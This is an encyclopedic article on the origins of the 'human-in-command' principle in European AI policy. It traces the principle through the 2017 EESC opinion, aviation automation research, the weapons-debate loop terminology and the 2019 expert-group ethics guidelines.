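# Origins of the human-in-command principle in European AI policy

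## The institutions and the earlier vocabulary of human control

Human-in-command is the principle in European artificial intelligence (AI) policy that people should keep control of AI systems and decide whether, when and how to use them. The bodies that invoke it disagree about what being in command requires and who should be in command.

The phrase "human-in-command" entered EU policy in 2017 through an opinion by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, workers and other organised interests. In April 2019 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, defined it alongside two older terms, human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop. By then aviation researchers, military lawyers and human rights campaigners had long argued about how much control a person keeps over a machine that acts by itself. Some of their language is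 close enough to the Committee's to raise the question of where the phrase came from.

### Two advisory bodies

The Committee dates from 1957 and sits in Brussels. The EU's official profile, *European Economic and Social Committee*, gives its current membership as 329. National governments nominate the members, and the Council of the EU, where those governments meet, appoints them for renewable five-year terms. Each member chooses one of three groups to join. Group I represents employers, Group II represents workers, and Group III represents other civil society organisations, including those of farmers, consumers and the professions. According to the Committee's *Members & Groups*, members are independent and serve all EU citizens.

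The Committee can advise but cannot legislate. According to a European Parliament (2024) fact sheet, Article 13(1) of the Treaty on European Union does not list it among the EU's institutions, and Article 13(4) gives it the task of advising Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Most of its opinions respond to a request from one of the three, but it also issues own-initiative opinions, which nobody has requested. In the EESC's outline of the procedure, the Committee's Bureau authorises the work and the groups appoint a rapporteur, who drafts the text, often with a small study group. A specialised section discusses the draft and seeks consensus, and the full Committee then votes on it by simple majority.

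Such an opinion does not bind any government, company or EU institution. Its weight is political, because a text that both employers and trade unionists have voted for is harder to dismiss as one side's demand. Getting both to agree may require wording broad enough for each side to read in its own way. The Committee's Employers' Group later invoked human-in-command to argue that the EU should enforce its existing law, according to the Bulgarian Industrial Association's *EESC Employers' Group lodges counter-opinion*.

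The Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chose its 52 members from universities, companies and civil society, and asked them to draft ethics guidelines. Unlike the Committee, which the EU treaties establish, the group existed because the Commission wanted advice on one subject. Its guidelines were not binding, because an expert group cannot adopt legislation. EU legislation on a subject like AI needs the approval of Parliament and the Council, normally on a proposal from the Commission. The experts offered the guidelines for voluntary use and wrote in their own name, without committing the Commission to their views. The Commission could use the guidelines when it drafted legislation, but did not have to.

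### In the loop and on the loop

The loop in the two older terms is the cycle an automated system repeats as it takes in information, works out a response and acts on it. With a human in the loop, a person is part of that cycle, as when an email program drafts a reply but sends it only after the user presses the button. With a human on the loop, the system runs through the cycle by itself while a person watches and can step in. With cruise control, for example, the car holds its speed while the driver watches the road and can brake at any moment.

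The two differ in practice when the person stops paying attention, because the unread email stays in the drafts folder while the car keeps driving at the same speed.

Usage is looser than these examples suggest, and the experts of 2019 had their own wording for both terms. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply human-in-the-loop to any approach in which people take an active part in a system's operation, whether by giving feedback, checking outputs, making decisions or labelling data. They trace the term to three fields: aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person must authorise consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person's interactions with a system train it further. Aviation and the weapons debate had developed a fuller vocabulary of control before the Committee wrote its opinion.

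### Command in the cockpit

Charles Billings, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, had spent 35 years observing and working with pilots, airlines, air traffic controllers and aircraft manufacturers when he set out a philosophy of automation for airliners in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991). Highly automated aircraft with crews of two had been flying for ten years, and accident rates in the United States had held level or declined. But Billings saw a new class of mishap, which arose from the way crews and automation worked together. In accidents at Detroit and Dallas, the crews had apparently not checked the configuration of their aircraft before take-off, and the automatic warning that should have alerted them also failed. At Bangalore, the automation of an Airbus A320 worked as its designers had intended, but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances.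 Incident reports described less serious cases of the same kind. Airlines had installed altitude alerts and configuration warnings as a second line of defence, but after years of dependable service pilots were treating them as the first line.

Billings accepted automation but did not think it could replace the pilot. Weather is unpredictable, and aircraft fail in ways no designer has foreseen, as a DC-10 did at Sioux City in 1989 when an engine failed catastrophically. People are good at picking a signal out of noise, reasoning under uncertainty and forming concepts, and he judged that no computer of the time could match them outside narrow, well-understood domains.

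Billings based his argument for command on responsibility. US aviation regulations give the pilot in command essentially unlimited authority so that the pilot can carry ultimate responsibility for the safety of the flight. Billings took it as an axiom that the human operator must be in command. He then identified six conditions that must be met for the axiom to hold in practice.

- The operator must be involved, with an active role, either in controlling the aircraft directly or in managing the people and machines to which control has passed.
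- To be involved, the operator must be informed, through a continuing flow of information on the state and progress of the flight.
- The operator must be able to monitor the automated systems, because those systems are fallible.
- The systems must be predictable, since a pilot can spot a failure quickly only by comparing what the system does with what it normally does.
- The systems must also monitor the operator, because people fail too.
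- Each party must know what the other intends. Without that, neither can tell a mistake from a plan.

The two conditions that follow predictability, which short summaries of Billings tend to omit, make the supervision mutual. The pilot has the authority, but the machine also checks the pilot. The scheme demands more than the word "command" suggests, because a pilot who lacks information, or whose system is too complicated to predict, has the responsibility without the means to fulfil it. Billings worried about this, and asked whether the richness of cockpit information and the complexity of automation were making pilots less likely to stay fully in command.

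In Billings's scheme, the commander is the person operating the aircraft, a limit that bears on the later European phrase. Billings took seriously the question of whether to automate a task at all, and he wanted designers to ask how much automation was necessary and why. But he addressed that question to the people who design and buy aircraft, and the pilot commands whatever equipment they have chosen. His second NASA report on the subject, *Human-Centered Aviation Automation* (Billings, 1996), extended the principles from aircraft to the wider aviation system, including air traffic management.

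### The triad in the weapons debate

Campaigners against autonomous weapons needed a different vocabulary to separate the weapons they would tolerate from those they wanted to outlaw. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, set out three categories. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only when a human commands it. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do both without any human input or interaction. The report introduces these categories as a common way of dividing robotic weapons, although people often credit Human Rights Watch with inventing them.

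Human Rights Watch added a doubt about the middle category, on-the-loop weapons. Its term "fully autonomous weapon" covers all out-of-the-loop weapons, plus on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop. In support, it quoted Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such robots but thought oversight useless if the operator merely rubber-stamped each engagement. Whether a weapon with an override button counts as fully autonomous may therefore depend on whether the operator has enough time and information to use it. Billings had earlier made much the same point about cockpit automation.

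The categories did not match official usage exactly. In a review of a US directive on autonomy in weapons, Human Rights Watch (2013) paired its on-the-loop weapons with the directive's "human-supervised autonomous weapon systems". The directive calls out-of-the-loop weapons "autonomous weapon systems", but it also applies that term to human-supervised weapons, so the term covers two of Human Rights Watch's categories.

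The triad has no "human in command" category, although the word "command" appears in the definition of in-the-loop weapons, where it means an order to fire. All three categories describe what an operator does once a weapon is in the field, not who decides whether to field it. Human Rights Watch dealt with that decision separately, by asking states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons through a binding international instrument.

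### Precedents, not sources

No known document traces the Committee's phrase to Billings or to the triad. In the Polish text of its 2017 opinion, *Sztuczna inteligencja* (EESC, 2017), the Committee backs the call by Human Rights Watch and others for a ban on autonomous weapons. *Keeping Control* (2021), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, mentions the human-in-command approach and the support for a ban in a single sentence. But nothing in the opinion's passage on the ban suggests that the Committee also took the campaigners' terminology.

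The case for an aviation origin rests on resemblance alone. "Pilot in command" is an old legal title, and a drafter could have adapted it without having heard of Billings. Catelijne Muller, the Dutch member of the Workers' Group who drafted the opinion, used to be a lawyer. Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence* presents "in command" as one of two legal concepts she wanted to see in EU texts. In that account, a machine may take some decisions, provided a human can explain its reasons. Billings and the triad are therefore best treated as precedents, because others had already met the problem and worked out parts of an answer.

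### Parliament and the electronic person

A closer match in wording comes from inside the EU. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament, which cannot propose EU legislation itself, adopted a resolution asking the Commission to propose civil law rules for robots. *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) calls it essential to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times". Three and a half months later, in the press release for the EESC's opinion *Artificial Intelligence*, Muller asked for people to retain control over machines "at all times". The words are too ordinary to prove borrowing, but the Committee did know Parliament's work. Its opinion relies on a list of six areas of EU law that Parliament's technology assessment panel had marked for possible revision, and the same panel had supplied a study for the resolution.

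Parliament applied its idea of control to surgical robots by endorsing "supervised autonomy", under which a human surgeon always makes the initial plan of treatment and the final decision to carry it out. Under a model licence annexed to the resolution, designers should also build in obvious kill switches. But most of the debate concerned liability. Members reasoned that the more autonomous a robot becomes, the less it resembles a simple tool in someone's hands, and that the traditional rules might then fail to identify who must pay for the damage it causes.

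Their remedies included compulsory insurance for owners or producers, on the model of car insurance, and a compensation fund. The last of six options was to create, in the long run, a legal status for at least the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. This would put a robot in a similar position to a company, which can own assets and be sued in place of its shareholders. Parliament asked the Commission only to explore the idea when assessing the impact of future legislation, and held in the same resolution that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. Critics nonetheless treated the option as a plan. In April 2018 experts in robotics and AI told the Commission in an open letter that the idea was "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and could breach human rights (Cuddy, 2018, *Robot rights violate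 human rights, experts warn EU*).

The opinion's official record, the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), shows that the Committee decided to write it on 22 September 2016, almost five months before Parliament voted on the resolution, so it did not begin as a reply. Parliament's file, however, has a procedure number from 2015, so the argument over robots was already under way when Muller started drafting. It was still going on when she finished. On 31 May 2017, the day of the Committee's debate, Robohub's *Livestream* (2017) told readers to expect conflicting views, above all on legal personality for robots, which the Committee opposed.

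## The 2017 opinion of the European Economic and Social Committee

On 31 May 2017 the Committee adopted Muller's opinion by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. The vote showed little of the disagreement that Robohub had told its readers to expect. Only 17 members withheld their support, so the employers cannot have opposed the text as a group. They did oppose a later opinion on AI, which passed by 142 votes to 103, according to the EESC. Some of the press missed how broad the support was in 2017. City A.M.'s *Artificial Intelligence is a threat to society* attributed the findings to the Workers' Group and called Muller its spokesperson. She belonged to that group but wrote the opinion as rapporteur for the whole Committee.

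The EU's Official Journal published the nine-page opinion on 31 August 2017 as 2017/C 288/01. After a fourteen-point summary, the opinion discusses eleven areas in which the Committee saw AI raising problems for society, including ethics, safety, work, warfare and superintelligence. The Committee uses the phrase "human-in-command" in four places but does not define it.

The wording had settled before the plenary debate. The Committee's section for the single market, production and consumption approved a version on 4 May. The EESC's *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2017), the text of that version in Muller's native Dutch, has the same numbered points as the final Polish text and uses the phrase "human-in-command" in the same four places. Both versions keep the phrase in English, but only the Polish one explains it, in points 1.6 and 3.42, as an approach based on human control.

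| Point | Subject | What the Committee wants |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Summary of recommendations | A human-in-command approach, with responsible, safe and useful development of AI, in which machines remain machines and people keep control of them at all times |
| 3.25 | Work | A part for workers in developing the systems they will use, so that they keep enough autonomy and control (human-in-command) and still enjoy their work |
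| 3.27 | Education | Teaching for everyone, from an early age, in how to work with AI, so that people can keep autonomy and control in their work (human-in-command) |
| 3.42 | Superintelligence | The same approach as in point 1.6, now covering the deployment of AI as well as its development |

### Machines that remain machines

In points 1.6 and 3.42 of the opinion, the EESC called for people to keep control over machines. It repeated the demand in a position paper in English, asking that "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times" (EESC, 2019).

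Small differences between the language versions affect how much human control the opinion calls for. In the Dutch text, people will keep control in point 1.6 but will be able to keep it in point 3.42, while the Polish text has "able" in both places. The wording with "able" is weaker because it lets a machine act alone for long periods, as a car does on cruise control. The Committee probably needed to allow this, since it listed self-driving cars and automated financial trading among existing uses of AI and objected to neither.

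Point 3.42 closes the passage on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human intelligence. In point 3.41, the Committee reports Stephen Hawking's warning that creating general AI, a system capable of any intellectual task a person can perform, would mean the end of humanity, because it would then develop at a pace people could not match. The Committee adds that some experts therefore want a "kill switch" or "reset button" so that people could deactivate or restart a system that had run out of control. Parliament had already included kill switches in its model licence for robot designers. The Committee neither endorses nor rejects the idea, and then recommends a human-in-command approach.

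The Committee may have seen a kill switch as one way for people to stay in command, in which case the principle includes at least a power to override. Or it may have been offering human-in-command as an alternative, because people who have kept control throughout would not need an emergency stop. The rest of point 3.42 fits the second reading better. There, as near the start of the opinion, the Committee complains that discussion of superintelligence overshadows the debate about AI already in use. It seems to have wanted a principle that would apply to mortgage software as much as to superintelligence.

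Neither reading resolves Hawking's concern. If a machine improves faster than people can follow, they may lose control of it. The Committee recommends that people keep control at all times but does not explain how they could.

### Control over one's own work

The Committee also worried about AI's effects on work. It cited Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT, who called the current wave of technology a second machine age. It noted that earlier machines mostly replaced muscle power, whereas the new ones replace thinking and so threaten highly skilled staff as well as manual workers. It thought AI unlikely to take over all of anyone's tasks but expected almost everyone to see part of their job automated. Some harm had already begun, as algorithms often determined and distributed work without human intervention and AI offered more and more ways to track and monitor workers. Jobs could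 become poorer in content, and people could lose important skills.

The Committee preferred what it called augmented intelligence, in which person and machine work together and strengthen each other. It made this conditional on co-creation, in which workers help develop the systems they will work with. Otherwise the systems might be useless to them or leave them too little autonomy and control. The opinion adds "human-in-command" in brackets here as a label for the worker's autonomy and control. The term has the same meaning in point 3.27, where the means of securing such control is education, with particular attention to ethics and privacy.

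A worker can lose command in this sense even when people fully control the machine. Suppose a warehouse installs a system that assigns tasks to its order pickers. The managers chose the system, set its targets and can switch it off whenever they like, so people control it at all times, as point 1.6 demands. But if the system dictates every step of a picker's shift and nobody consulted the pickers about its design, the firm has done what point 3.25 was meant to prevent. Giving the managers finer control would not help the pickers and might leave them with even less freedom.

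Workers can also have autonomy without anyone controlling the machine. Nurses might help design a system for ordering supplies, find that it frees them for work they enjoy, and leave it running every night with nobody able to stop it. So the Committee made two demands under one name, and an organisation can meet either without the other.

Point 3.25 also gives workers less power than "command" suggests. They are to take part in development, but the Committee does not give them a right to refuse a system or turn it off. A later opinion (EESC, 2019) went a little further and required that workers learn to stop machines in an emergency.

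The Committee observed that most AI development was done by Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, and treated this as a problem of access to the technology. It is also a problem for co-creation, because a warehouse picker whose employer buys a finished product has had no part in making it and can at best influence how the warehouse sets it up.

If workers and employers shared ownership of AI systems, workers would have more control over them. The Committee mentions shared ownership among proposals then in circulation, along with a tax on AI and an unconditional basic income, but says only that such measures are worth researching.

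The Committee also treats managers as people at risk. In point 3.21 it asks governments, employers and unions to involve managers and professionals in the changes, so that they stay on top of events instead of falling victim to them. The Dutch version says they should remain "de baas" (the boss) of developments. This is a third kind of command in the workplace, between a worker's command over a task and a firm's command over its machines, but the Committee does not apply the phrase "human-in-command" to it.

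### What to leave to AI

The Committee develops the idea of command most fully in passages that do not use the phrase. One of these is point 3.12, which ends a discussion of transparency. The Committee had noted that AI was reaching further into people's lives, helping police forces decide whom to watch, mortgage lenders whom to lend to and insurers whom to cover. Users already found many systems very hard to understand, and increasingly so did their makers, especially with neural networks, which learn from examples and often work as black boxes. The Committee therefore called for systems that people can understand and check, and whose workings someone can explain after the event. The Dutch word *controleerbaar* means open to checking, which is different from being under someone's control, since an auditor can check a loan decision a year later without having controlled it.

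The Committee also says it must be established which decisions people may leave to AI, which they may not, and when human intervention is desirable or required. A mortgage lender, for example, would need to know before installing a system whether software may refuse an applicant at all and, if so, whether an employee must be able to intervene. But the Committee gives no criterion for sorting the decisions, and because the Dutch sentence is in the passive ("it must be established"), it does not say who should sort them.

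Years later, the Committee linked this demand to the human-in-command approach. In its opinion on the proposed AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, it gave this "long advocated" approach as the reason why certain decisions should remain the prerogative of humans. The 2017 opinion is compatible with that reading but does not make the link itself.

The Committee held that AI systems contain no ethical values of their own, so people have to supply them, and it called for a single global code of ethics for developing, deploying and using AI. It also wanted a rule that nobody may put a system into use unless it meets specific requirements for internal and external safety (point 3.8). Internal safety means that the system itself works, for instance that it resists hacking and does not crash. External safety means that it behaves safely in society, including in unfamiliar or unpredictable situations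 and after it has gone on learning in use. The Committee wanted policymakers, specialists in AI and safety, companies and civil society organisations to set these requirements together.

Being in command could require three powers: deciding whether and when to use AI, setting its bounds, and overriding it. The opinion gives some support to each. Point 3.12 supports the first, and the code of ethics and the safety requirements support the second. The human intervention in point 3.12 supports the third, as does the kill switch if the Committee meant to include it. But the Committee never groups these powers under the phrase "human-in-command", and most of this support lies outside the four places where the phrase occurs.

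In point 3.24, the Committee says that governments and the social partners (organisations of employers and workers) can determine how AI is further developed and applied at work. In the Dutch version, it says they should seize that chance "with both hands". It adds that they should ask what people are good at, such as creativity and empathy, and which tasks people want to keep doing themselves.

The Dutch and Polish texts differ in the sentence that introduces this. In the Dutch text, technology is not something that simply happens to us, while in the Polish text it is not taking control of us. The Dutch wording rejects fatalism about decisions that people make, whereas the Polish wording denies that machines are making them. The difference may only be a translator's choice, but it parallels the one between points 3.25 and 1.6.

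### Robots as persons and as weapons

Parliament had asked the Commission to explore electronic personhood for robots. The Committee was most definite in opposing this and any other form of legal personality for robots or AI systems. It mainly argued that liability law makes manufacturers careful because they may have to pay for the harm their products do. If the robot became liable instead, that incentive could disappear. The Committee called this a moral hazard, the economist's term for the carelessness of people who do not bear the consequences of the risks they take. City A.M. misunderstood the term and reported that the Committee feared an effect on morality.

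The Committee also expected people to misuse such a legal form, and it rejected the comparison with companies, arguing that a natural person always bears the final liability behind a company. This last argument is weaker than the first, because limited liability protects shareholders from losing more than they have invested, and a bankrupt company can leave its victims with nobody to pay them. The argument from incentives does not depend on this contrast with companies, though. If companies can already leave victims unpaid, that is a reason to hesitate before creating another kind of entity that could do the same.

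Legal personality also gives meaning to the phrase "machines remain machines", which is otherwise close to a tautology. A law that made a robot a person would, for the purposes of that law, turn a machine into something else. The Committee does not draw this link, and the phrase may have been only a slogan. But of all the developments the Committee discusses, legal personality for robots would most plainly contradict it.

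The summary and the body of the opinion differ slightly on autonomous weapons. In point 1.14 of the summary, the Committee supports the call for a ban without qualification. In point 3.39 of the body, it supports the call but adds that a ban deserves serious examination and consideration, which suggests it had not yet accepted the proposal. It also welcomes the expert talks planned for 2017 under the UN convention on conventional weapons, and wants them to cover AI in cyberwarfare too.

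The term "human-in-command" does not appear in the passage, but a ban is the fullest use of the power to decide whether to use a technology, because the decision is made before any operator is involved. The ban also resolves, for one kind of system, the question the Committee left open in point 3.12.

### "If, when and how"

The best-known explanation of the phrase comes from the press release, in which the EESC quotes Muller on machines remaining machines and explains that she meant more than technical control. In her view, people should also decide "if, when and how" AI is used in daily life, including which tasks to hand over to it, how transparent it should be, and whether they want it to perform certain jobs, give care or make medical decisions. She argued that people should also decide whether to accept AI that may endanger their safety, privacy or autonomy.

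These words do not appear in the opinion, so members did not vote on them. Members did vote for a similar statement in point 3.12, but it concerns which decisions AI may take. Muller's "if" also covers whether a society wants AI in a field such as care at all. A hospital could satisfy point 3.12 by requiring a doctor to confirm every diagnosis a system proposes, but on Muller's account, someone should first have asked whether the hospital ought to use the system.

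The gloss also shifts the emphasis between the demands. In points 3.25 and 3.27, the worker's autonomy was part of what "human-in-command" meant. In the press release, the phrase covers control over machines and society's choice about using them. Muller also calls there for labour strategies so that workers "keep autonomy and pleasure in their work", but this is in a separate quotation and she does not call it human-in-command. The press release therefore presents the worker's autonomy as a goal of labour policy.

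She argued that "it is up to us to decide" whether AI should give care, but this leaves open who "us" is. Suppose a care home wants a robot to lift its residents, the staff want to keep doing the lifting, the residents disagree with one another, and the law permits either. All of these people are human and could claim to belong to the "us", and her sentence gives no way to choose between them.

### Muller a year later

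By June 2018 Muller was chairing the Committee's permanent study group on AI, and she spoke to the press ahead of a summit on European AI strategy that the Committee was to hold on 18 June. Agence Europe reported that she proposed two legal concepts. The first was that the degree of risk should determine who decides. Where the risk is high, a human should take the decision, possibly with a machine's help. This supplies the criterion missing from point 3.12, but only as a principle, since Agence Europe's report gives no measure of risk and no examples.

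The second concept, being "in command", had a narrower meaning here than in the 2017 press release. Requiring that a human be able to explain the reasons for a machine's decision ensures accountability more than control. An insurance clerk who has to answer for a system's rejection of an applicant might be able to explain it and still have had no power to stop it. Billings's pilot, by contrast, needed to understand the automation in order to act on it.

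The condition is still the most testable thing Muller attached to the phrase. The opinion had described neural networks as often containing decision processes that nobody could understand and that there was no way to explain. Together with the 2018 remarks, this description would bar an insurer from letting such a network decide applications until somebody could explain its decisions. It is unclear whether Muller would have accepted so strict a result, because "explanation" can mean anything from a full account of the calculation to a sentence about the applicant's income.

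She also dismissed criminal liability for machines as absurd, saying that "there will always be a natural person to pursue". Her claim goes beyond the opinion, in which the Committee discussed civil liability for damage. It matches the Committee's wish to keep responsibility with people, but it sounds more like a prediction than an argument. When a system has many makers and users, it may be hard to find the person to pursue.

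Agence Europe reported that the opinion's drafter was delighted that the Commission had adopted her suggestions "almost 100%", after her 2017 paper served as a basis for its April 2018 communication on AI. This is her own estimate, so it is better evidence of how she saw her influence than of how much the Commission adopted.

### Who is the human?

*A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (Stix, 2021) cites the opinion and two other European documents as evidence that actors within the EU consider "human-centric" and "ethical AI" important. This is accurate, but "human-centric" is broad enough to cover everyone the Committee might have had in mind.

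The human in "human-in-command" is people in general, as opposed to machines, in points 1.6 and 3.42. In the press release, it is society making choices about its own future. In point 3.24 it is governments and the social partners, and in point 3.25 it is the individual worker. Employers are included only through their organisations, as one half of the social partners, although in most workplaces they choose a system and can switch it off. The Committee also did not use the phrase for the people about whom a system decides, such as the mortgage applicant, although it worried about them elsewhere.

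This breadth probably helped the opinion pass. Employers and trade unionists could both vote for people keeping control of machines, with employers taking "people" to mean the firm and trade unionists taking it to mean the worker. The opinion does not specify which of the two takes priority when they disagree.

It is just as unclear what would breach the principle. If control at all times meant that a person had to approve each action, automated trading would breach it, but the Committee did not raise that objection. If an off switch were enough, almost any system on sale would comply, including the warehouse system that directs a picker's work all day. The Committee must have meant something between these two standards, but it did not indicate what. It also did not define how much autonomy for workers would be "sufficient".

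It seems clear that a law making robots legal persons would contradict the opinion, as would a company that put a system into use without any safety requirements, or developed a complementary system without involving the workers meant to use it. But the Committee objects to each of these separately, and all three objections would stand if "human-in-command" were removed from the text.

The opinion also does not mention the older terms human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop, so readers cannot tell from it whether a supervisor who watches an automated system, ready to stop it, is in command of the system or only on the loop.

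## How the term entered the expert group's guidelines, 2018 to 2019

The expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019 defined human-in-command, which the Committee had not done. The group's draft, published less than four months earlier, contains neither that term nor the two older terms that the guidelines list with it, so someone added all three in between. Muller is the obvious candidate, because she wrote the Committee's opinion and then joined the expert group. But the evidence for this is limited to dates and wording, since no known record names who proposed the phrase.

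### Muller joins the experts

On 9 March 2018 three commissioners announced that the Commission would set up an expert group on AI. Muller welcomed this and said it fully met the requests the Committee had made nine months before. EU Reporter's *#EESC backs Commissioner Ansip's outline of forthcoming #ArtificialIntelligence strategy* lists four of them: a European code of ethics for AI, a European AI infrastructure, a check on whether existing laws were fit for AI, and support for innovation, especially for the common good. Human-in-command is not on the list. Her remark shows that the Commission was now recruiting people to write the code of ethics the Committee had wanted, but not that the Commission had accepted the principle.

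The group first met on 28 June 2018, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019), an account by the lawyer who coordinated the group's work at the Commission. The list of members gives Muller's affiliations as the EESC and ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI that she had helped to found. ALLAI's other two founders also belonged to the group, according to its *EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Other members included Thiébaut Weber of the European Trade Union Confederation and people from Airbus, Google, SAP and the main federation of German industry.

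### The Committee's requests to the group

While the experts were drafting, the Committee issued a second own-initiative opinion, on AI and jobs, which the Official Journal published on 6 December 2018. According to the EESC's summary, the opinion recommended that the coming guidelines "draw a line in the sand" for interaction between workers and intelligent machines, and include principles of transparency for employers who use AI to recruit, assess and supervise staff. The phrase suggests a limit that employers may not cross, which would go further than the Committee's 2017 call for workers to take part in development. The summary does not specify what that limit should be.

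In its position paper of January 2019, the European Economic and Social Committee again asked for a guarantee of the human-in-command approach, in much the same words as in 2017. The expert group had just published its draft guidelines and was inviting comments, but the Committee was not proposing an amendment to them. According to a footnote, all the views in the paper come from opinions the Committee had already adopted. The paper describes the guidelines as still "to be prepared", and its only specific requests to the experts concern transparency in hiring and assessment and the protection of workers' data. The demand for human-in-command appears in the introduction and is not addressed to anyone in particular.

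### The draft of 18 December 2018

The *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), from the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, set out ten requirements for AI systems. The fourth, "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)", deals with the issues that human-in-command later covered.

The experts began this requirement with the machine's autonomy, which a footnote sorts into five levels. At the lowest level, a program gives fixed responses to fixed stimuli, and at the fourth it works out its own actions towards a goal that somebody has given it. How much governance a system needs depends on its level of autonomy, where people use it and how strongly it affects individuals or society. Where the effect on society is greater, good governance may include more or earlier human intervention. For instance, a benefits office might have an official check a refusal before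 it goes out instead of waiting for the claimant to appeal.

The same passage allows users, particularly at work, to deviate from a path or decision that the system has chosen or recommended. This is the closest the draft comes to the firm limit the Committee set.

The checklist at the end of the draft has further questions under this heading. Organisations should ask whether they have provided for human control at each stage, if needed, whether there is a "stop button" for systems that learn or make decisions on their own, and who in the organisation is responsible for verifying that people can and will govern the system properly. The Committee had never asked who should be responsible for this verification, although its own principle depended on the answer.

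Other parts of the draft addressed control by the people AI affects. Under the principle of autonomy, consumers and users had a right to decide whether to be subject to decisions by AI, to opt out and to withdraw. Under the sixth requirement, a system that helped someone had to support them in pursuing their own preferences and limiting its intervention. The draft thus already contained versions of all three powers (deciding whether to use AI, setting its bounds and overriding it), but it scattered them over several pages and mostly gave them to users.

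Footnote 13, on the rights of consumers and users, goes furthest for workers. It refers to a right to decide, individually and collectively, how AI systems operate in a working environment, and adds that provisions might be needed to keep AI systems from constraining employees' capacity to make their own decisions. A collective right to decide would give a works council or a union more power over the employer than taking part in development, as the Committee had wanted, because participants can be heard and then outvoted. The right covers how a system operates but does not clearly extend to whether the firm installs it, and it appeared only as a footnote in a draft of voluntary guidelines.

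### Three months of revision

More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft, and representatives of the member states discussed it with the group on 22 January 2019. Metzinger (2019), a philosopher in the group, gave the remaining timetable in a slide presentation. The group was to start revising the text in response to the comments on 1 February. It would seek agreement in principle on the first two chapters, which included the requirement on oversight, on 14 February. It was to deliver the guidelines on 20 March, after a last meeting on 18 and 19 March. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019) confirms that the group delivered the revised text that month, and it was published on 8 April. Human-in-command must therefore have entered the text between 18 December and about 20 March. It may have been there by mid-February, given the plan for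 the first two chapters.

The group cut the ten requirements to seven. "Human agency and oversight" came first and covered much of what the draft had split between the governance of AI autonomy and respect for human autonomy. Both the heading and the text beneath it shifted the emphasis from the machine to the human. Smuha also writes that the group separated lawful AI from ethical AI, after critics complained that the draft conflated law and ethics, and added guidance on conflicts between principles.

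Smuha recalls that the most disputed subject was whether the risks should include artificial general intelligence and artificial moral agents, machines that form their own moral judgments and act on them. The experts argued about this until the last hour of their last meeting. In 2017 the Committee had recommended human-in-command partly as an answer to superintelligence. The 2019 definition does not mention superintelligence, so experts could accept it just as easily whether they shared such fears or thought them absurd.

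### The definition, clause by clause

The final guidelines present the three terms as ways of achieving human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group considered neither possible nor desirable in many cases. With a human on the loop, a person can intervene during the design cycle and monitors the system in operation. This differs from the term's meaning in the weapons debate, where the operator on the loop could override a weapon while it was running. The experts did not say whether the person monitoring the system can act on what they observe.

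Human-in-command means that a person can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use the system "in any particular situation". This can include deciding not to use it, setting levels of human discretion during its use, or ensuring that people can override its decisions.

The first part of the definition concerns what the system does as a whole. Suppose a bank uses software to block suspicious payments. An employee in the loop approves or rejects each block. A person in command would also see that most of the blocks fall on customers who send money to relatives abroad, a pattern that no single case reveals. This requires more than the Committee did in 2017, when it wanted people to control machines but did not mention watching their accumulated effects. Few people can judge all the legal, economic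 and ethical consequences of a system alone, so the capability probably belongs to an organisation, or to someone with a staff. The definition requires only the capability, so a board that could review the blocked payments but never does would still satisfy this part.

In the second part, the phrase "in any particular situation" narrows the meaning most. The "if" in Muller's "if, when and how" had covered whether a society wants AI in a field at all. The group kept "when and how" and tied both to the situation at hand. This could mean a single case, such as one patient, or a type of case, such as night-time admissions. On either reading, the system already exists and is available for use. A hospital that decides each evening whether to switch on its admissions software has this power, even if its staff and patients had no say in the purchase.

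The definition does not require any of the examples that follow "can include". The power of non-use follows from the second part of the definition anyway, since anyone who can decide when to use a system can presumably also decide, in some situations, to leave it off. Setting levels of discretion is likewise part of deciding how to use the system. The word "can" matters more for override, which does not follow from the second part. The hospital may choose freely when to run its software and still have no means of reversing an admission the software has made. Read strictly, the guidelines allow such a hospital to claim that it is in command. In Billings's account, the person in charge of a cockpit could not have claimed this without the power to override.

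This reading is arguably too strict. The guidelines are advice to practitioners, the list may only illustrate what command normally involves, and someone who oversees a system's whole activity would want to be able to stop it. Many of the experts probably understood the passage this way, but it gives no basis for challenging a firm that understands it differently.

The group put its strictest rule on non-use outside the definition of human-in-command, in its new guidance on conflicts between principles. As Smuha quotes the guidelines, if there is no ethically acceptable trade-off, the development, deployment and use of the system "should not proceed in that form". This rule applies before anyone has built the system, and it leaves the developer no discretion.

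### Who sets whose discretion

The definition describes a capability to oversee and an ability to decide without specifying who should have them. The guidelines are addressed to "AI practitioners", defined as the people and organisations that develop, deploy or use AI, except those who use it as consumers or end-users. This suggests that command naturally belongs to the organisation that runs the system. The passage does specify that public enforcers "must" be able to exercise oversight in line with their mandate.

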